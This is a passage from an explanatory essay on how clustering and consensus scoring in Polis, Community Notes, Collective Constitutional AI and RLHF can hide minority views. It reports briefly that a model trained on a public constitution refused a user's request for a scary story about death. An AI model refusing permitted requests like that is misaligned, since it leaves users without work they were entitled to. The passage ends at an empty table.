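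Researchers can also fix the number of groups in order to measure polarization. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) always use two groups, to allow comparison across years and countries. They measure how far apart the two groups' average answers are, how much people differ within each group, and how equal the groups are in size. In their analysis of 14 questions from American election surveys, the separation between the groups rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024 on a scale from 0 to 1, with almost all of the sustained increase between 2008 and 2020. The other two measures barely changed.

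This avoids having to choose k and doesn't require people to identify with a party. Young and colleagues also see an advantage in assigning everyone to a group, because having many people in the middle then lowers the measured polarisation, whereas otherwise they would drop out of the data. Their results hardly changed when they used two PCA axes instead of three, or skipped PCA.

The rise is good evidence that Americans' opinions on different issues have become more closely linked. In 1988, for example, the two groups had almost the same average view on abortion, and they later moved far apart. But the rise isn't evidence that a gap has opened between two camps. In a single bell-shaped cloud, the difference between the groups' average answers to any question is about 1.6 times the spread of answers multiplied by their correlation with the main axis, so stronger correlations increase the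 separation even if the cloud never splits.

### Fairer clusters

K-means can leave some people far from the centre of their own group, which is why Grossi points to research on *fair clustering* and lists the fair grouping of participants as an open problem. Researchers use "fair clustering" for different goals. One is to give every cluster roughly the same share of each protected group as the whole population. That makes sense when a cluster determines who receives a service, but it would be a mistake for opinion groups. It would spread disabled drivers evenly across the groups even if they all held the same view, turning a bloc minority into a crosscutting one.

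Another approach comes from the theory of proportional representation. If *n* people are divided into *k* groups, any *n*/*k* of them have a valid complaint if a single new centre would be closer to every one of them than their current centres are. With 120 residents and three groups, a complaint needs 40 people, which is exactly the number who want the exemption. Their complaint would probably fail because half of them support the closure and the parking charges and half oppose both, so a shared centre would have to lie between the two sides on those questions. It would be closer to all of them only if enough statements concerned the exemption.

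This kind of fairness also doesn't depend on whether the groups are separate. When k-means cuts a bell curve in half, the most popular alternative centre is in the middle, and about 31 per cent of people would prefer it. A complaint needs the support of half the people, so the two artificial groups are fair by this standard.

### What people make of the groups

A group created by the clustering matters more if people start to treat it as real. Young and colleagues cite research on "false polarization", which finds that people consistently overestimate how far apart political groups are. A map with two coloured areas could reinforce that belief, but a list of statements that both groups support could correct it. Polis's designers hoped for this correction, which was still untested in 2021.

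Gelauff describes a later randomised trial by Venkat (2024), which showed summaries of a Polis conversation to a nationally representative sample. One summary came from Polis, one from a method based on voting theory, and one from an algorithm that analyses arguments. People felt better represented by the voting-theory summary than by the Polis summary. This comparison did not measure whether seeing opinion groups changes people's views or makes them think of themselves as members of a camp.

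## Does requiring agreement from every group protect minorities?

Polis also uses its opinion groups to rank statements. Counting agreements alone would put the most popular statement first, even if one group rejected it completely. Group-aware consensus instead multiplies the groups' agreement rates:

score of statement *c* = product over all groups *g* of (1 + agreements in *g*) / (2 + votes in *g*)

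The added 1 and 2 are the same smoothing terms that Polis uses to choose representative statements. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. If one group's rate is near zero, the whole score is too, whatever the other groups think. Small and colleagues say this helps to "protect from tyranny of the majority".

### The same votes in different groups

Suppose 100 people vote on a statement, and 80 accept it and 20 reject it. The statement's score depends on how the software groups the voters.

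| Grouping | Agreement rates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 50, with 10 opponents in each | 41/52 and 41/52 | 0.62 |
| Two groups of 50, with all 20 opponents in one | 31/52 and 51/52 | 0.58 |
| Opponents in their own group of 20, beside two groups of 40 | 1/22, 41/42 and 41/42 | 0.04 |
| The same, after the opponents' group merges with a group of 40 | 41/62 and 41/42 | 0.65 |
| Five groups of 20, with 4 opponents in each | 17/22 five times | 0.28 |

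A minority can block a statement only if it makes up most of a group. Every row contains the same votes, but the minority has a veto only in the third. In the second row, all 20 opponents are in one group, but they share it with 30 supporters, so the score hardly falls.

The grouping also affects which statements rank highest. If 70 per cent of every group accept a second statement, it scores 0.48 with the two groups in the first row, below the first statement's 0.62. With the three groups in the third row, it scores 0.33, above the first statement's 0.04.

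Group-aware consensus protects a minority more when its members form their own group than when the same number are split across groups. Of the six residents, four support closing the centre to cars, and four would agree that no driver should be exempt. The closure scores 0.21 because its two opponents, Els and Frank, form their own group. "No driver should be exempt" scores 0.33 because its two opponents, Dirk and Els, are in different groups.

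Even a minority that votes as a bloc has to be large or distinct enough for the software to give it its own group. Polis usually reports only two groups, and the silhouette coefficient tends to favour merging small groups. In the table, such a merger raises the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.65.

### Small groups, many groups and the status quo

Once a small group exists, its members have a great deal of influence. If everyone in a group of three agrees with a statement and one of them switches to disagreement, the group's agreement rate falls from 4/5 to 3/5 and the score drops by a quarter. The same switch in a group of 50 lowers the score by 2 per cent. Smoothing limits this influence a little, because a group of three who all object still has a rate of 1/5, compared with 1/22 for a group of 20. People who coordinate their votes may also get a group of their own more easily than people who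 share only one objection.

Adding groups lowers scores even when opinion is the same in all of them, as the last row of the table shows. A unanimous statement scores 0.96 with two groups of 50 and 0.79 with five groups of 20, so a convener can't compare scores between conversations with different numbers of groups. Taking the *k*th root of the score, where *k* is the number of groups, would largely solve this without changing the ranking of statements within a conversation, but it wouldn't restore the veto a minority lost when its group was merged with another.

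A veto also protects only people who want to prevent something. Dirk and Els want the town to add an exemption, but that statement scores 0.17 because most people in group A and half of group B don't support it. If the town acts only on statements with high scores, drivers with limited mobility will keep their current arrangements. A rule that selects statements in proportion to their support would better serve minorities who need a change.

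### Which statements win?

A statement can score high only if few people in each group object to it, which favours broad statements. Most statements that both sides supported in the Uber consultation were broad, though the demand for liability insurance was more specific.

Popular statements can be concrete. In 2018 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss how to improve their city. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) lists the ten statements with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement. One was that officials with connections to a project should not vote on it, which 509 people supported and 23 opposed. The list also includes calls for cheaper internet service and better traffic flow on a named road. The ranking does not take opinion groups into account, but so few people disagreed that group-aware consensus would probably also rank these statements highly, unless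 the opponents formed their own group.

Writing statements to win agreement seems to make them vaguer. Polis's developers gave the language model Claude a summary of the Bowling Green conversation and asked for new statements likely to win consensus. Claude wrote sentences such as "Our differences make us stronger" and proposed improvements without saying who should make them. The developers didn't test whether residents would agree with these statements.

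A ranking that favours broad statements can give negotiators a useful place to start, and Polis reports the groups' disagreements separately. But it is a poor guide to what matters most to people, because it pushes down the questions that divide them most. In the small town, for example, it would put the car-free centre near the bottom.

### Community Notes uses a scale instead of groups

Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, looks for agreement across a divide without sorting people into groups. Volunteers write notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system began in 2021 as Birdwatch and at first showed a note if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were "helpful". In February 2022 it switched to the method that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*. They argue that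 working without clusters is an advantage over Polis because it requires fewer assumptions.

The method is a *matrix factorisation*, which approximates a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each row and column. It predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n*, from 0 to 1, as

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ is higher for lenient raters. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that the software learns from the ratings. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero. The term *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. In the original design, X showed a note if its *i*ₙ was at least 0.40.

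Suppose ten people at +1 on the scale rate a note half a point higher than their usual ratings would predict, and nobody else rates it. The extra half-point could reflect either the note's helpfulness or its viewpoint. The fitting procedure penalises large values of both, but it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily. It therefore attributes about five sixths of the half-point to viewpoint, leaving *i*ₙ at 0.08. If ten people at −1 also rate the note half a point higher, a shared viewpoint can't explain both sets of ratings, and *i*ₙ rises to almost 0.5.

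The result is different if the note divides people over something unrelated to the scale. Suppose half the raters at each end give it an extra half-point and the other half give it half a point less. Both *i*ₙ and *f*ₙ are then zero, as they would be if everyone found the note average. A minority spread across the scale still lowers the note's helpfulness in proportion to its size, but the model doesn't identify its members as a group.

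Matrix factorisation did better in tests than the old 84 per cent rule. In a survey experiment, Twitter users who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post than users who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old rule, the reduction was 22 per cent. In a later survey, the reduction for matrix factorisation was 26 per cent. Democrats also found its notes more helpful than those chosen by the simpler methods, by about three percentage points, and Republicans did by about ten.

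### What happens to disagreement off the scale?

Wojcik and colleagues used a single scale because they had only about 124,000 ratings and a second scale barely improved the predictions. They expected to add more scales as the system grew. By 2026 researchers had more than 200 million ratings, but each of X's models still used only one scale.

The scale captures a real political division. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared it with independent estimates of political positions in 13 countries and found that it matched the main ideological divide in each. In the United States, about 95 per cent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side, and about the same share of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

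In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found a second division among raters, largely independent of the first. Adding it to the model reduced the error in predicting hidden ratings by 6 per cent, while adding a third reduced it by only 0.3 per cent more. Raters' positions learned from other topics also helped predict how they would rate notes about COVID and Ukraine, so the second division doesn't just reflect the notes' topics. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions, but they had no direct measure of trust.

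They then looked at notes that hardly divided raters politically and had at least 100 ratings. X published 71.5 per cent of the fifth that were least divisive on the second axis, and 11.7 per cent of the fifth that were most divisive. This doesn't prove that X wrongly suppressed the most divisive notes. Their estimated helpfulness was low even in a model with both axes, so adding an axis would not get them published under the current rule, and some may be worse notes. But the one-axis model loses the information that people at one end of the second axis found them helpful.

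X would still have to decide how to use that information. If it required agreement across both divisions, which is stricter than the present rule, it would publish fewer notes. If it accepted agreement across either division, it would publish more, including some that only people who trust institutions find helpful.

### The costs of waiting for agreement

In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, X displayed only 12 per cent of notes that called a post misleading, and 85 per cent never reached a conclusive status. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X displayed 6.9 per cent of election-related notes, compared with 14.7 per cent of all notes in the same period. It displayed 39 per cent of notes about scams and impersonation.

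When groups disagree, a veto that protects people from a majority's opinions can also block the correction of a false claim, even if the facts are easy to check. One false claim in June 2026 was that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 votes. According to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, none of the fifty notes written to correct it appeared.

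The system doesn't give all its raters equal influence either. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of raters produce 80 per cent of the ratings, so the scale depends heavily on the most active raters' views. The 2022 design also excluded raters if fewer than 66 per cent of their early ratings matched the provisional results. Together with a similar filter for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of all raters before the final calculation.

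In September 2022 X also began requiring raters to have a record of agreeing with final outcomes before they could write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that the share of raters on the minority side of the scale then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and that those who remained were closer to the centre. They interpret this as strategic conformity. They suggest instead giving more weight to raters whose ratings are consistent with their own past behaviour, so that someone who reliably disagrees with the majority keeps their influence. This method predicted unseen ratings better than X's.

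*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) describes a similar movement more favourably. It compares the months before and after X abandoned the 84 per cent rule. Raters' positions became less polarised and their interactions less organised into two opposing camps, although the share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 per cent. Independent evaluators scored the later notes higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

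Neither study can establish cause, because other things on the platform changed at the same time. Their interpretations are also hard to distinguish using only ratings, because people would move towards the centre of the scale whether they had become more open to the other side's notes or were copying the majority to keep their privileges.

### Which divides should a system bridge?

Polis and Community Notes are examples of what *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) calls bridging, which aims to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, making room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. Bridging doesn't require people to end up with the same opinions. Approval from people who usually disagree, which the paper calls *diverse approval*, is only a signal that something may serve this goal. For example, videos of puppies could win diverse approval without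 improving political debate.

Ovadya and Thorburn leave open how a system should identify the divides that matter. Votes alone may not distinguish a deep political conflict from the difference between librarians and people who like fishing. Polis and Community Notes use whatever divisions best explain the votes or ratings, without assessing whether those divisions matter. This can favour a division because many statements concern it, or because the most active raters care about it.

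Some agreements across a divide are also harmful. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of people on the left and right who share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. If that minority's members are spread over both political groups, a statement expressing the prejudice could score 0.62, as in the first row of the table. Ovadya and Thorburn add that bridging one divide may worsen another, and that a formal measure may be unable to balance the two effects.

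Organisers could define the groups themselves. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, distinguishes between bridging methods that learn groups from the data and those in which people specify them. Organisers in the town could ask who has a disabled driver's permit and include permit holders' agreement rate in the product. This would give permit holders a veto however k-means grouped the participants. But the organisers would have to decide who else deserved a veto, and each additional veto would make it harder for any statement to succeed.

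### Is this consensus at all?

Connor objects to the word "consensus" itself. In the tradition she draws on, people reach consensus by talking to each other, whereas Polis's developers treat it as a pattern that already exists in people's opinions and that a computer can find. Connor argues that this creates "illusions of consensus" because it separates opinions from the relationships and conflicts in which people form them.

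Her example is Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam. After the association tried Polis once, he told Connor that the software had identified consensus although there were "no substantive connections between the statements". He believes that consensus requires discussion in person. The association decided to build its own alternative, partly because it was also concerned about data protection.

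This is one convener's experience, and Connor found no other public criticism like it. She also describes consensus statements as those with the most agreement within each group, which isn't the same as multiplying the rates across groups. But the complaint about connections applies to both measures. Suppose two groups of 50 people vote on ten statements, and in each group a different five people reject each statement. Every statement has 90 per cent support and scores 0.78, so the list looks like a shared programme, but every participant rejects one of the ten statements and nobody accepts the whole list.

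Discussion also excludes people. Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, said in a 2022 interview that a few people write most of what appears on social media, while voting takes so little effort that everyone can take part. Connor points out that Megill had earlier given a more technical reason for not allowing replies: votes without replies form a matrix that machines can analyse. The two reasons are compatible, but people who vote separately still haven't reached an agreement with each other.

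The developers' better defence is that they always intended further steps after the vote. Small and colleagues describe the map as something "to be fed to subsequent processes", and in Taiwan those included face-to-face meetings. Connor acknowledges that some supporters see Polis only as a supplement to discussion. In a meeting, participants could discover that ten popular statements are incompatible.

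That defence depends on a convener holding the meeting and inviting people whose objections the ranking has hidden. If Dirk and Els arrive to find "No driver should be exempt" listed as common ground, they have to argue against a supposed consensus before they can argue for the exemption. No meeting follows when Community Notes decides whether to display a correction, or when a developer turns the highest-scoring statements directly into rules for a language model.

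## What happened when clustered public input was used to train a language model?

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, turned the highest-scoring statements from a Polis conversation into training rules for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that they believe this was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. An Anthropic post with the same title explains several of the decisions in more detail.

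The training method, Constitutional AI, starts from a written list of principles called a constitution. For each prompt, a grader model picks the one of two responses that better fits one of the principles. Those choices help train the reward model that shapes the language model's responses. Anthropic's staff had written the 58 principles used for the company's own model, Claude. By replacing that list, the researchers could change the values in the training and leave everything else the same.

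### From a thousand people to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools couldn't balance the sample by race. Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, people submitted confused and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would cause little bias, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product have neither read about it nor discussed it, and the filter excluded them before the voting began.

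The researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the submissions, and it left 275 statements for the analysis, about a quarter of the number submitted. Conveners in Gelauff's collection rejected less than half of the submissions.

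Many of the removed statements were duplicates or nonsense, but moderators also removed some proposals that the training couldn't carry out, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Another rejected statement would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. Anthropic concedes that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions.

The average participant voted on about an eighth of the 275 statements, so filled-in averages made up most of the vote matrix. Polis's usual combination of PCA and k-means produced two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members. These add up to more than 1,002 because the raw data included participants the researchers later removed as invalid.

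Huang and colleagues then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the two groups' agreement rates. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95 ideas, because they worried that training might fail on a constitution very different from one that had already worked. This set the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85 per cent of each group agrees with it. More than half of the statements fell short. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, the public's could have included less popular ones.

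Next, the researchers merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't gain weight just because several people had submitted it. Ten statements about objectivity became four principles, and three about people with disabilities became one. Anthropic was unsure about this choice because keeping the duplicates would in some sense have reflected majority opinion better.

Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two responses, which changed some meanings. "The AI should never provide misinformation" became "Choose the response that is least intended to provide misinformation", which turns a ban into a comparison and adds a condition about intent. The finished list had 75 principles. About half of the list's concepts and values overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution, according to the company's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional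 AI public input process* (2023).

### What the ranking left out

Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that failed because the groups disagreed: that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. Other statements failed because few people in either group supported them. These included "AI should have emotion", "AI should not give advice" and a proposal not to train AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

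The researchers wrote both of the statements that divided the groups. They argue that their seed statements probably made little difference to the final constitution, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. That may be true of the list of principles, but seed statements can also affect how the software divides people into groups, and every statement's score depends on those groups.

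The procedure removed most of the conflict in the seed statements. The researchers had labelled eight of the 21 statements as potentially controversial, including some about free speech, marginalised communities, historical injustice and support for democracy. Only one of the eight, a rule against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart in the finished constitution. Nine of the other thirteen survived, alone or merged with similar statements.

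Leaving out a disputed value doesn't make a model neutral about it. If a user asks a question that sets individual liberty against the common good, the model's response will depend on its other training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

Some of the surviving principles also leave most of the decision to the grader model, such as choosing the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or "more convenient", or that has "the most good qualities". Connor criticises language models for producing generic statements that almost anyone could accept, but people wrote these principles, and the ranking favoured them.

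Huang and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides". Their polarisation index is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when agreement and disagreement are equal, and its median was 0.25. But they calculated it after moderation, and Polis's priority weights had probably given popular statements more exposure. The result shows that Americans who follow AI news agree on many general rules for a chatbot, but not that they would agree on how to apply them.

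### What a crosscutting minority could have achieved

If a tenth of the participants, spread evenly over both groups, had wanted a principle that nobody else supported, its score, the product of each group's support, would have been about 0.01. Submitting the same idea repeatedly wouldn't have helped them much, because moderators removed duplicates. Even if they had formed their own opinion group, their principle would still have needed support from the other groups to score well.

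Members of the smaller group would have had more power to keep a principle out. If all 1,094 people in the raw data had voted on a statement, 107 opponents from the smaller group could have pushed it below the cut-off, whereas it would have taken 197 from the larger group. Opponents spread evenly over both groups would have needed 164 people, or 15 per cent of the total.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". A bare majority couldn't have added a principle, since 51 per cent support in each group gives a score of only 0.26. A minority that wanted a new principle would therefore have found it even harder to add one than under majority rule.

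Minorities could still benefit when most other people agreed with them. Under the principle on disability, responses should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, a subject Anthropic's constitution didn't specifically address. The published analysis doesn't show whether disabled participants wrote the original statements or how they voted on them. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups.

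The process was representative only of people in the United States, so people elsewhere had to rely on the participants to think of them. Anthropic's constitution has four principles about choosing responses unlikely to offend people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The researchers included a seed statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, but the public constitution has no such principle. On this point, Anthropic's staff had done more for people outside the United States than the public process did.

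### How the trained model differed

Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small model of the time. It trained the "Public" model on the new constitution and the "Standard" model on the company's own. All other training data and settings were the same. The table compares both with Claude Instant 1.2, the version publicly available at the time. Elo scores come from people's choices between two models' responses, and a higher score means people chose the model more often.

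| Test | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU), correct | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The new constitution did not make the model less capable. The only notable gap in the table is in harmlessness, where the Standard model leads by 22 points, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, but their table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning. Anthropic's post reports no significant difference.

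The clearest difference was in social bias, measured with BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The Public model had lower bias scores than the Standard model in all nine categories, especially for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls the overall difference "clear but small". The disability principle may explain part of it, but the two constitutions also differed in many other ways, including length, wording and how often they encouraged good behaviour instead of discouraging bad behaviour. To learn whether public input itself reduced bias, the researchers would have needed to compare the Public model with models trained on new constitutions that the public hadn't written.

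OpinionQA uses public opinion surveys to compare a model's answers with those of different political groups. Both models' answers were slightly closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives', and the new constitution didn't measurably change that balance. But the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's.

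The Public model's lower scores on OpinionQA may reflect what participants asked for, though they seem like a failure for a model trained on public input. Huang and colleagues attribute the scores to the model more often declining to give political opinions, probably because of its principles about impartiality. People who want a chatbot to keep out of politics don't want it to answer surveys the way they would, so measuring whether a model shares their opinions doesn't show whether it behaves as they would like. OpinionQA also compares political groups, so it could miss a minority spread across all of them.

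On factual controversies, the Public model was often more willing to answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landings were real, while the Standard model said it had no view. The Public model also refused to tell a very scary story about death, in line with the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", while the Standard model told one. The refusal shows how a popular general rule can fail a user who wants the opposite. Two of the researchers designed the prompts to reveal such differences, so the examples can't show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

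None of the tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows specific principles. Some principles may also have had little effect in training. Anthropic used the same prompts for both models and later called this "likely a mistake", since some public principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. Testing representation directly would have meant asking members of both opinion groups, and people who had voted against the successful principles, to judge the finished model.

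### Public input since 2023

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that did not use opinion groups. OpenAI had earlier run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. For this exercise, it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four responses to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

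People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two approaches to find changes that would bring the rules closer to participants' preferences. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that increased agreement. In the other, a researcher proposed changes after reading participants' responses. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others, but OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched their intentions.

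This method can't create artificial camps, but an average can hide the same minorities. Agreement of 80 per cent could mean that everyone disagreed with the rankings a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of the participants always did. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. That research might lead to several default behaviours instead of one. OpenAI published the data, so other researchers can look for minorities that the average hides.

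*Apertus* (2025), which describes a language model from Swiss public institutions, instead asked people about a set of written principles, the 11 articles of a Swiss AI Charter. Survey respondents said how far chatbots should follow each article, and in a separate task people ranked the articles by importance. For training on controversial topics, another language model rated responses from 1 to 9 against the whole charter. Its instructions didn't include the importance rankings, so how much each article counted when they conflicted depended on the rating model.

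Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution that the company published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges external reviewers and lists several Claude models among its authors. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, objects that under this constitution "Anthropic decides", and that such a comprehensive text leaves less room for democratic disagreement. Lawfare leaves open whether outside reviewers will gain any real authority to change the document.

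| Exercise | What people judged | How their judgments were combined | Who settled the final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Short statements | Product of agreement rates in two groups, cut off at 95 ideas | Researchers, by merging and rewording |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Four responses to each prompt | Agreement with a model's rankings, and proposals based on shared preferences | Internal reviewers |
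| Apertus, 2025 | 11 written articles | Approval of each article, then one model's rating against all 11 | Developers, with a rating model weighing the articles |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Drafts, by invited reviewers | No voting formula | Anthropic |

All these exercises concern how a model should behave, not whether a company should build or release it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that a handful of executives and officials still make those decisions without political accountability, and cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. Huang and colleagues had warned that work like theirs could distract from the need for public input into such decisions. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) suggests another way for the public to gain influence, by turning people's reports of their experiences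 with AI into evaluations that decision-makers might use. This would bring up problems nobody thought of when writing principles, but somebody would still have to decide how to combine the reports.

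## Whose preferences does a single reward score lose?

Collective Constitutional AI turned votes into written rules. More often, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's pooled choices between pairs of responses.

The reward model's scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

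chance of preferring A = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 means a 73 per cent chance. Training looks for the scores that make people's actual choices as likely as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)) over all comparisons. If a share *p* of people prefer A to B, and *d* is the score difference, the average loss per comparison is

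−*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*d*)

The slope of this expression is σ(*d*) − *p*, so the loss is smallest when σ(*d*) = *p*. That gives

*d* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, the difference between the two scores is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Anyone who knows this difference can calculate that 40 per cent preferred B, so averaging hasn't yet removed the minority.

### How 60 per cent becomes 98 per cent

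The minority's preferences nearly disappear in the next step, when developers train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. This training maximizes the model's average score minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It discourages the model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

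This problem has an exact solution, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field. The best model multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(*r*/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two responses, this means

odds of producing A = starting odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/λ)

With a penalty strength of 0.1, training raises the annotators' odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, which is 57.7. A model that starts out equally likely to give either response therefore ends up giving A 98 per cent of the time. The table shows how often it gives A for other majorities and penalty strengths.

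| People who prefer A | Score difference | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 67% | 0.693 | 67% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last row matches the town, where two thirds of the residents don't want an exemption for drivers with limited mobility. With λ at 0.1, about one answer in a thousand would include the exemption.

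Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With no penalty, a majority of 51 per cent gets every answer, an extreme case they call "preference collapse". A penalty strength of 1 preserves the split in the table only because the starting model was neutral. If the starting model had given A 90 per cent of the time, the trained model would give A 93 per cent of the time.

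Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for varied output, which makes a 60/40 split the best solution regardless of the starting model. When they trained two language models this way, the mismatch between the models' responses and the reward model's preferences fell by 29 and 41 per cent. Even then, a person who wants B still gets A most of the time, and if the 40 per cent had overlooked an error in B, the model would repeat that error in 40 per cent of its answers.

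### What pooled comparisons can't show

A reward model fits the same scores whether 40 per cent of people firmly prefer B and the rest firmly prefer A, or everyone is unsure and picks B 40 per cent of the time. Asking everyone to compare A and B a second time would distinguish the two cases. Everyone with a firm preference would repeat their first answer, but only 52 per cent of the unsure people would.

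Pooling also removes the links between one person's answers to different questions, so the reward model's scores are the same whether or not the same people are outvoted each time. Suppose 40 per cent of people prefer the losing response on each of three prompts. If they are the same people each time, 40 in every 100 never get the response they want, compared with about six if dissent on one prompt is unrelated to dissent on the others.

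A vote matrix would show the difference because it has a row for each person. A crosscutting minority like Dirk and Els exists only as a pattern across those rows, so nobody can find it in pooled comparisons, however many there are. Some datasets don't keep the rows. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined four datasets to compare different pools of annotators, but two were unusable. HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores without annotators' identities, and PRISM, a collection of people's rated conversations with language models, has only one person judging each conversation.

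### Pooling works like a Borda count

With more than two responses, one score per response usually can't fit every comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, which is how often each response wins, averaged over all opponents. Halpern and colleagues trace the proof's central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

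At the best fit, changing any single score can't reduce the loss, so each response's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. The actual rate is the Borda count. For every response, the predicted rate is the average of σ(*t* − *r*(opponent)) over all opponents, where *t* is the response's own score. This average increases with *t*, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

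The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, randomly drawn pairs and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. Real reward models learn from limited data and score every response with the same set of parameters, which can cause worse failures. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted in this way can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

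*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the Borda result with five people ranking three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

| | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
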